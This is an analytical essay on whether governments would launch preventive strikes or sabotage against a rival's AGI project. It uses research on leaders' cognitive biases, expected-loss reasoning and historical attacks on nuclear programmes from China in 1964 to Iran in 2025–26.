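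In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein studied how established powers dealt with growing competitors and concluded that leaders tend to procrastinate about long-term threats. Competing requires sacrifices now, and cooperating with the rising state brings immediate gains. This tendency would help explain why governments did little about a rival's AI for years. It is a weaker guide once a leader believes there are only six months left to act.

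### Who gets the blame?

A leader who starts a war is held responsible for it, while the harm from delay may come under a successor. Levy notes strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. Even a successful attack may earn a leader little gratitude. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A leader who destroyed an AGI project would find it even harder to claim credit, because nobody could show what the finished system would have done.

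Given this incentive, even a leader who judged every probability correctly could wait longer than is good for the country, because the country would bear losses that the leader would not.

AGI could weaken the incentive to delay by arriving quickly. If the rival succeeds in six months, the president who received the warning may still be in office and have to explain how they responded to it. Political insecurity can also make leaders more aggressive. *The Politics of Diversion* found that leaders at greater risk of losing power were more aggressive in starting conflicts, which fits the theory that leaders use foreign conflicts to distract people from trouble at home.

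### Why hawks might win

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon published *Why Hawks Win* in *Foreign Policy*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the article argues that common biases predispose leaders to military action over diplomacy. In their longer version, Kahneman and Renshon argue that a leader listening to a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments deserve.

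One reason leaders may favour attack is overconfidence. New business owners typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, though only about a third of small businesses succeed. In a war game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves, though the effect was statistically significant only among men. An overconfident leader would expect an attack to work better and cost less than it would, much as Rumsfeld did before the invasion of Iraq.

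People also read too much hostility into what rivals do. In a classic experiment, participants who read essays for or against Fidel Castro tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written, even after learning that the writers had no choice of side. A leader who makes the same mistake will see a rival's AGI project as a bid for dominance, even if the rival began it out of fear or for profit. More thinking may not help. When researchers asked players in a computer game to spend several minutes imagining the other players' motives, the players became more suspicious. Thinking longer has also made people more confident in mistaken judgements, so a leader who spends a month studying the rival could become readier to attack without any new evidence.

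Kahneman and Renshon's most relevant example for AGI is *pseudo-certainty*, the habit of ignoring the first stage of a two-stage gamble. In one experiment, people had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage of a game, and had to choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reached it. Most (74 per cent) chose the sure $30. But when the same odds were presented as a single choice between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent preferred the $45. An adviser who says that the country will certainly be at the rival's mercy if the project is decisive encourages the leader to ignore *p*, the probability that it is decisive. Cheney's one percent doctrine made this mistake a policy by treating a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty.

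Most of this evidence comes from experiments unrelated to war. Kahneman and Renshon say they found no deep reason for the biases to favour hawks. They add that the effect of optimism is less clear when a dispute could still end in either war or a settlement, because leaders can also be too optimistic about talks. They count *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, as a hawkish bias because it makes concessions painful. But they say it also contributes to status quo bias, which would discourage a leader at peace from attacking. The biases seem more hawkish in decisions about settling a conflict than in decisions about starting one.

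### A missed gain or a looming loss?

*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when facing gains but accept it when facing losses. Most people prefer a sure gain of $850 to a 90 per cent chance of winning $1,000, but would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than accept a sure loss of $900. Levy uses this to explain why a declining state might choose war. Leaders who think their state is losing its position and all their options are bad may gamble to keep that position. His example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

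People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who sees a rival's AGI as a missed gain, such as profits and prestige that go to someone else, should therefore be reluctant to risk a war over it, while one who sees it as a loss of the country's security should be more willing. What people count as a loss can change quickly. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while others valued the same mug at $3.50. An American president could come to regard a lead of a few months in AI as something the country owns, and a Chinese advance as a loss. A Chinese leader who had grown used to being behind might see American AGI as a missed gain, unless it seemed to threaten what China already had.

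But seeing the rival's AGI as a loss can also favour waiting, if the loss from attacking looks certain and the loss from waiting doesn't. Suppose that an attack is sure to work but means a loss of 50, while holding back means a 60 per cent chance of losing 100. Attacking has the smaller expected loss, 50 rather than 60. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, however, the typical person finds that 60 per cent chance only about as bad as a sure loss of 47, and so holds back.

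Now suppose that decline looks certain and would mean a loss of 60, while a desperate attack has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding any loss and a 70 per cent chance of losing 100. This time, holding back has the smaller expected loss, at 60 rather than 70. But the typical person finds the gamble about as bad as a sure loss of 55, and so attacks.

Advocates of delay describe the losses from war as certain and the danger from AGI as speculative. This framing is the one most likely to make people take the risk of waiting, whether or not waiting is the better choice. An adviser who wants a strike can make people more willing to risk war by presenting the country's decline as inevitable. A leader could check for the influence of framing by asking to see the same estimates presented both ways.

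### How much could the biases matter?

The next table uses the earlier example, where *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *e* is 0.8. It shows how high *p* must be before a leader with each bias prefers attacking now to never attacking. The sizes of the biases are invented, except for the doubling of the harm from an attack, which roughly matches the bias of the reluctant parents in the vaccine experiment.

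| How the leader weighs the choice | Attack if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Fairly | 12.5% |
| Counts the harm from attacking twice | 25% |
| Counts later losses at 70 per cent | 17.9% |
| Ignores the half of *L* that would fall on a successor | 25% |
| Expects the war to cost half as much as it really would | 6.3% |
| Counts the harm twice, but expects half as much of it | 12.5% |

In the last row, the two biases cancel and the leader makes the right decision by accident. A tendency to see the rival as hostile, by contrast, raises the leader's estimate of *p* but doesn't change the threshold. So even if we know that a leader has several biases, we can't tell which way the overall error goes unless someone can measure how strong each bias is in people who actually make such decisions.

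### Do leaders choose like students?

Experience can weaken some biases. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which frequent traders of sports memorabilia were less inclined to overvalue what they owned. But in another study, professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students, even about their own field. The memorabilia traders had made many similar deals and could soon see how each one turned out, but no leader gets that kind of practice at preventive war.

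*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to keep a policy when the question presented it as the status quo, and more likely to persist with a failing project after spending money on it. The wording of a problem also strongly affected the risks they took. Holding office clearly does not remove these biases, and may attract people who have them. The results support both sides, because attachment to the status quo favours waiting, while sensitivity to wording lets a skilful adviser push a leader either way.

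Soldiers may differ more from students. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave students and American military officers the same counterterrorism problem, found significant differences between the two groups, and so warned against generalising from students. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) covers much more evidence. It compares 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and concludes that political scientists tend to exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

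Students are therefore a better guide to leaders than one might expect, at least in questionnaires. But a questionnaire can't reproduce months of secret briefings or the experience of knowing that a decision might kill people. Leaders also decide with advisers, who could catch a mistake or reinforce it. According to Kahneman and Renshon, groups seem to be worse than individuals at abandoning a failing course of action.

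### Do democracies avoid preventive war?

If voters punish leaders for wars, democracies should start fewer preventive ones. Schweller (1992) made the strongest version of this claim in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, arguing that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. According to the paper, leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, while declining democracies accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or strengthened themselves, depending on the rising state's type of government.

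Iraq became the obvious counterexample to Schweller's claim. Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), published three weeks before the invasion, said Iraq would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought. Levy thinks Schweller's claim was too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. The number of exceptions depends on how preventive war is defined. Levy says he can't think of any war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. It may have been necessary for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, but other causes were necessary too.

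Public opinion seems to restrain leaders less than the theory requires. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a poll from before the Iraq war in which 66 per cent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preferred preventive war. In November 2003, 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when pollsters described specific threats. Brodie thought the American public would back bold action only if it was very angry or very frightened, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten it enough. A president who wanted to strike an AGI project would therefore probably talk about a specific danger, such as a rival's ability to shut down the power grid, and say little about the balance of power.

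If Schweller is even partly right, the restraint would apply much more to Washington than to Beijing, which is currently behind in the race and so the more likely attacker. Studying American voters and presidents could then lead readers to underestimate the risk of an attack. The pattern Schweller describes is also limited to wars. A covert operation that voters never hear of avoids most of the political backlash, so a democracy might avoid preventive war and still carry out preventive sabotage.

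### What the leader already believes

*All Options on the Table* (2021), by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark, puts more weight on individual leaders than on institutions or universal biases. Whitlark argues that leaders bring beliefs about nuclear weapons into office. Some think the spread of these weapons is dangerous everywhere, while others think it depends on who gets them. Leaders also differ on whether they could deter a particular enemy once it had the bomb. Those who expect proliferation to be dangerous and the enemy to be hard to deter are the most likely to seriously consider a preventive attack. Two presidents could therefore read the same intelligence and reach different decisions.

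A leader who seems to be delaying may instead believe that deterrence will work even after the rival succeeds. Such a leader has no attack to postpone, and may ask for more intelligence only because refusing outright would offend the generals. An observer could tell the difference if the intelligence became more alarming, because a procrastinator would become more uncomfortable, while a leader who trusted deterrence would mostly stay calm.

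Leaders have had about eighty years to form beliefs about nuclear weapons, and some had thought about them for decades before taking office. Few can have thought about AGI for that long. Many will have got their views recently from advisers, companies or the press, and may hold them less firmly. Leaders with weakly held views should be easier to persuade with evidence, but also easier to sway by how the choice is described.

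## What have leaders done about rivals' nuclear programmes?

No leader has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI project, but leaders have been deciding whether to attack nuclear programmes since 1942. Like AGI, the bomb threatened to shift the balance of power, and no one could be sure who would get it or when. These cases also have an advantage over experiments on students, because real leaders made the decisions and faced the consequences.

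### How often do leaders attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. (Kreps is the political scientist who thinks the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than AGI itself.) *Attacking the Atom*, a later study by the same pair, covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Most attacks came during wars already under way. The Allies sabotaged and bombed a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq hit each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks since 1941, both by Israel.

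Leaders have considered peacetime attacks much more often. Most of the cases in the table come from Fuhrmann's survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The last two rows add more recent cases.

| Who considered attacking | Target | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | No attack |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No attack |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No attack |
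| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Attack |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No attack |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No attack |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No attack |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No attack |
| United States | Syria | 2007 | No attack |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Attack |
| Israel | Iran | Until 2025 | Attack |
| United States | Iran | Until 2025 | Attack |

Four of the twelve cases ended in an attack. The true proportion is probably lower, because bombing leaves more evidence than a secret decision not to attack. Israel carried out three of the four attacks, and other governments attacked in only one of nine cases, so much of this record reflects one country's view of its neighbours.

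Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis of the cases up to 2000 found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the state building the bomb before, if that state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. By 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps were describing a history of violent conflict as typically necessary for an actual attack. FORRT, a replication project, reports in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that another team reran the original code on the same data in 2020 and got the same estimate for violent conflict. That rules out a computing error, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for other technologies.

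Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with what some leaders have said. According to Fuhrmann, India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials feared condemnation, and the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. One explanation is that the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so the attackers faced conventional retaliation at worst. The finding therefore provides almost no evidence about how a leader would react to the prospect of nuclear retaliation.

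A few governments have considered attacking states that already had nuclear weapons. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya wanted to attack Israel in 1981, but none of the three countries did so. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site during the 1991 Gulf War but missed.

### China, 1963–64

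In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what American officials did about China's nuclear programme.

American officials knew very little about China's nuclear programme at first. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. In July 1963 American officials thought the Lanzhou plant had room for fewer than half of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need to make weapons-grade material. The plant produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1964. If saboteurs had destroyed Baotou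 that year, as some officials hoped, China could probably have tested its bomb anyway.

Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. He and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, also discussed whether several hundred commandos could reach Baotou by air, but Kennedy doubted that their planes would get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff planned a conventional air attack, but it would have needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear one. In 1963, American envoys twice asked whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside, but the Soviets refused to discuss it.

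Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. Because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States, he expected Chinese leaders to want the bomb mostly to deter an attack and to use it cautiously. In April 1964 he finished a study of the military options. He warned that an attack might miss undiscovered facilities and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences.

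In the terms of the earlier examples, Robert Johnson lowered the estimates of *L* and *e* and raised the estimate of *C*. He did not need to see inside the Chinese programme, which was further along than he realised. Waiting was useful because he used the time to study what would follow if the project succeeded. A leader worried about AGI could order a similar study years before any six-month warning arrived.

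On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that it was better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack without allies. They would reconsider if the two countries were already fighting. Johnson agreed the same day. Apart from that exception, they had chosen to accept a Chinese bomb, rather than to postpone the decision while they gathered more intelligence. The choice also suited Johnson politically, because the election was seven weeks away and he was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater. Nobody can tell how much of the restraint was due to good judgement rather than politics.

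The agencies never correctly predicted when China would test its bomb. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists wrote that it could come at any time, but that they expected it within six to eight months.

China then promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. That seems right, but the Soviet case shows that a government can change its mind about the stakes after attacking has become much more dangerous. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against his country. In August 1969, with Soviet and Chinese troops fighting on the border, the Soviet government threatened to attack those weapons. By then China had had the bomb for nearly five years.

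The United States is in a similar position now. Attacking a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war because China has a nuclear arsenal. One consequence of accepting the Chinese bomb in 1964 is therefore that a president has fewer options against a Chinese AGI project. But if an attack in 1964 would have delayed China's nuclear programme by only four or five years, it probably would not have spared later presidents this problem.

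### Osirak, 1981

Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and in the late 1970s it was buying a research reactor, Osirak, from France. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that there would have been another Holocaust. If *L* is the destruction of the country, even a small *p* justifies an attack.

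Begin chose the date partly because the reactor was about to start up. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. American officials had worried about the same thing in 1963, when they tried to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor there was running. Begin's chance to attack was therefore closing years before Iraq could have had a bomb. An election three weeks later also gave him a reason to hurry, because he feared that his opponent would not attack, whereas an election had encouraged Johnson to hold back.

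Israel would probably have learned quite a lot by waiting, because French technicians were working at the reactor and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was monitoring it. Evidence from Iraq that became available after 2003 suggests that Begin overestimated the danger. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, writing in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, concludes that Iraq wanted the reactor for the expertise it would need if it later acquired a better one, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons there. According to a summary of her account in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the Iraqi programme was basically drifting in 1981.

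*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, partly because France refused to help again. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States left some Iraqi nuclear facilities untouched because it did not know they existed or where they were.

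Defenders of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, who was US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting before the raid, Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1990 without the raid either. The hardest thing to judge is what Saddam would have done without the raid, because he was already at war with Iran and that could have persuaded him to start a serious weapons programme anyway.

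The case shows a weakness in the rule for attacking. In the rule, *e* is the probability that an attack works, so the worst an attack can do is fail. If an attack makes a half-hearted rival determined, *e* is in effect negative. Suppose a half-hearted project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, and an attack would itself bring a loss of 10 and provoke the rival into a serious effort, raising that chance to 20 per cent. The expected loss is then 10 from never attacking and 30 from attacking. This danger is greatest when the rival's commitment is in doubt, because a rival already doing all it can has little room to try harder. China's commitment to AGI, as opposed to useful AI, is still in doubt.

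### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel showed the American government evidence that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but not that it was part of a weapons programme, because the agency had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, called President Bush and asked him to bomb the reactor.

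In 2007 Bush refused Olmert's request to bomb a Syrian reactor. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, he wrote that the air force could have destroyed it with "no sweat", but that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Four years earlier he had invaded Iraq because of weapons that did not exist, which made it politically harder to act on uncertain intelligence again. Olmert did not want to wait for diplomacy, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September.

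The two leaders had much the same evidence, so they differed mainly in how much they stood to lose. With the values from the earlier example (*p* = 30 per cent, *e* = 0.8 and *C* = 10), an attack is worthwhile if *L* is above about 42. A government that would lose 30 from a Syrian bomb should hold back, while a neighbour that would lose 100 should attack, and neither needs to be biased. Bush may also have expected Israel to act if he did not. A leader risks less by waiting when an ally is ready to attack, so his refusal is weaker evidence of caution than it looks.

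Israel also made retaliation less likely by not officially admitting to the raid until 2018, which let President Assad pretend that it had not happened. Syria bulldozed the remains of the reactor, and few foreign leaders complained. Bush may well have been right that an American attack would have caused severe blowback, even though the Israeli one caused little.

Syria did not rebuild the reactor. A few years later the country was in a civil war, and Islamic State captured the area around the site. Syria is the best case for a preventive attack in the nuclear record. Braut-Hegghammer suggests an explanation in the Belfer Center's brief. A state near the beginning of a nuclear programme may decide that rebuilding costs too much, whereas one with advanced technology can recover faster and has more people with an interest in continuing. For a state between these stages, an attack could have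 either effect. This is plausible, but Iraq's programme was also at an early stage in 1981, and Iraq tried harder after losing its reactor.

### Iran: two decades of waiting

Israeli and American leaders threatened Iran's nuclear programme for about twenty years before they bombed it. During that time, sanctions damaged Iran's economy, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the two governments, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges around 2010. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to small amounts of low-enriched uranium and gave inspectors wide access, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

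At the United Nations in 2012, Prime Minister Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb to mark how much enriched uranium Iran must not be allowed to have. By mid-2022 Iran had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium to make about one bomb if it enriched the material further. That was well past his red line, but Israel waited three more years before attacking. That wait fits one of the earlier tests for a bias toward delay.

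But an attack also became much less dangerous for Israel during those years. In 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliation, and damaged Iran's air defences. So *C* itself fell while Israel waited, although nobody in 2022 could have counted on that. A leader considering an attack on an AGI project might similarly hope that better cyber defences at home would make an attack less dangerous, but the rival would be improving its own defences too.

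In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its facilities out and could rebuild them without foreign help. In April 2024 Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel, and the two countries exchanged direct attacks again that autumn. By the time Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the two countries had a history of violent conflict, which typically comes before such attacks and was Fuhrmann and Kreps's main predictor of them.

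### What did Iran intend?

American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped working on a nuclear weapon in 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still thought Iran was not building one, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised a restart. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was larger than any state without nuclear weapons had ever had. Netanyahu said in June that Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. Trump rejected the agencies' view and said Iran was very close to having one.

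These claims were partly about different things. Iran's leaders might not have decided to build a bomb, even if they could have had one within months of deciding. Outsiders had good evidence about the uranium but much weaker evidence about the decision, which a few people could have made in private. The best argument for attacking in June 2025 was that proof of that decision might come too late. An AGI project raises a similar difficulty, because its developers may not decide what to do with a powerful system until they have it.

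Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June with heavier bombs that could reach deeper facilities. A ceasefire followed two days later. The day before Israel attacked, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

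### What the bombing achieved

Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's own intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon said one to two years. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. It has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes, and in the autumn of 2026 they could visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

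The most recent estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent is 440.9 kilograms, from the day the bombing began. The stockpile may be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. The attack reduced Iran's capabilities but also made them harder to assess, so a leader who attacks because the evidence is poor will probably have worse evidence afterwards.

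The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, just over eight months after the ceasefire. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear sites were again among the targets. American intelligence analysts did not expect the bombing to soften Iran's negotiating position, and in July they described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). A month later, Ben Ari (2026) wrote in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the war was draining American military stocks and political support while the nuclear programme remained unresolved.

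Iran retaliated fairly mildly in June 2025. Its missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and an attack on an American base in Qatar killed nobody. But in 2026 it disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and hit targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's data centres. Anyone who had used Iran's response to the first attack to predict its response to a second would have badly underestimated it. By September Iran's leaders thought they better understood their own strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to the assessments in Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

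It is too early to say whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb more or less likely. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer warned that bombing Iran might lead it to acquire a weapon sooner, because Iran could already enrich uranium but its elite had not agreed to build a bomb. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Khamenei, whom American agencies credited with suspending the weapons programme, died in the first strikes of the 2026 war, so whatever they had learned about his intentions is of limited use for predicting his successors'.

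### What changes when the target is an AGI project?

In all four peacetime attacks, the attacker had far stronger air power than the target, and the target had no nuclear weapons. Neither would be true if the United States or China attacked the other's AGI project. This is the largest difference between these cases and that one, and it favours waiting, especially over an open strike. The nuclear cases are a better guide to an attack on a project in a weaker country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for it.

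North Korea shows what can happen when the target acquires such protection. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war to stop its nuclear programme, until a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and an attack is now far more dangerous than in 1994. By waiting, the United States lost the chance to attack with tolerable losses. But it also avoided a war on the Korean peninsula that could have killed a huge number of people, and North Korea has not used its weapons in the twenty years since that test. Waiting still looks like the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than in China's case.

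The leaders in these cases also knew what a nuclear weapon does, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Even so, Kennedy and Robert Johnson disagreed completely about how much a Chinese bomb would matter, and views about AGI vary much more widely. In theory, uncertainty about AGI could favour striking or waiting, depending on whether a leader goes by the best guess or the worst case. The leaders who attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime mostly sounded convinced that they faced a grave danger. The 2003 invasion of Iraq came closer to an attack based on a possibility, but even then officials often claimed to be certain. So not understanding AGI probably gives most leaders a reason to hold back until an adviser persuades them that it threatens their country's existence.

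Nuclear programmes are slow, which gave governments time to think. Robert Johnson's studies took about a year and a half, and the pressure on Iran lasted two decades. A government with six months' warning of a rival's AGI could not finish studies as long as Johnson's. With so little time, a leader inclined to attack has a reason to do it early, and a hesitant leader is more likely to still be waiting for the studies when the chance disappears.

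The bombing of Iran destroyed enrichment plants but left the world unsure what had happened to 440 kilograms of uranium. An attack on an AGI project could likewise destroy the data centre but miss copies of the model's weights, which are much easier to copy and hide than uranium. This lowers *e* once the model exists. Israel avoided the equivalent problem at Osirak and al-Kibar by destroying the reactors before they started up. An attacker who followed that example would have to strike before the rival finished training the model, when nobody could yet test what it could do.

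Another difference is that inspectors were visiting Iran until the day of the attack, so bombing meant losing their information. No comparable agency inspects AI projects. A leader considering attacking an AI project would have less information to lose and could expect to learn less by waiting, which makes attacking look somewhat better than it did in Iran.

Political reactions to a strike are harder to predict. Robert Johnson thought that other countries might accept an attack on China's nuclear facilities if China was openly violating worldwide arms control agreements. No such agreements exist for AGI, and most people would regard a rival's project as legal. But the taboo against preventive strikes may be weakening. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American attack on Iran in June 2025 could become a precedent for such strikes by other nuclear powers.

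All three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified make an American attack on a Chinese project more likely. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and their foreign policies are far apart. But all of this was also true in 1964, when the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear programme. The factors are more mixed for a Chinese attack on an American project, because the United States is a democracy, and no country has attacked the nuclear programme of a democracy that lacked nuclear weapons. These patterns come from a few dozen cases at most, all involving targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about either country.

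The last difference is that AGI might give a rival more power than the bomb gave China. The bomb let China deter an attack, but it did not let China rule its neighbours or disarm the United States. The American government could misjudge when China would test, decide not to attack, and still keep most of its power. What happened in 1964 can therefore reassure a leader who thinks AGI would be roughly as important as the bomb, but not one who expects it to give a decisive advantage, because a nuclear China was tolerable only as long as the United States could still deter it.

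## Do analysts expect leaders to wait, and what would that do to deterrence?

Some researchers predict routine sabotage of AGI projects, while others predict a low risk of war over them. These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because some are about hacking a training run and others are about bombing a nuclear power. A rival that expects leaders to keep waiting has less reason to restrain its AGI project, so the predictions matter even before a crisis begins.

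### Sabotage as the normal response

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, expect governments to act and think that sabotage would be relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this view against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say it assumes that governments will believe a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate them, and will distrust its promises not to. It also assumes that governments will notice the danger in time and have some way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments do have a way, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

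Some critics doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider such measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but a weaker reason to expect an attack, which someone more senior has to order. The American military planned an air attack on China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but no president ordered it.

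Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, where sabotage came years before the bombing. If governments treated AGI the same way, they would begin sabotage early and put off open attacks for a long time. With only six months' warning, they might wait too long to attack openly.

Under the rule for attacking, a rational leader holds back when they expect an attack to do more harm than it would prevent, which will often be the case against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja's further claim, that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, is therefore too strong.

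### Who would start a war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash are more sceptical about war. According to Import AI, they consider what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The first three correspond roughly to the terms in the rule for attacking. The fourth changes the alternative to an attack from peace to a possible later war. Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *e* is 0.8, as before, but the leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an equally costly war later, which attacking now would prevent. The extra cost of attacking now is then 5, and the break-even value of *p* falls from 12.5 to about 6 per cent. A leader who sees the rival as a permanent enemy can therefore favour an attack even when the evidence about its AI is very weak.

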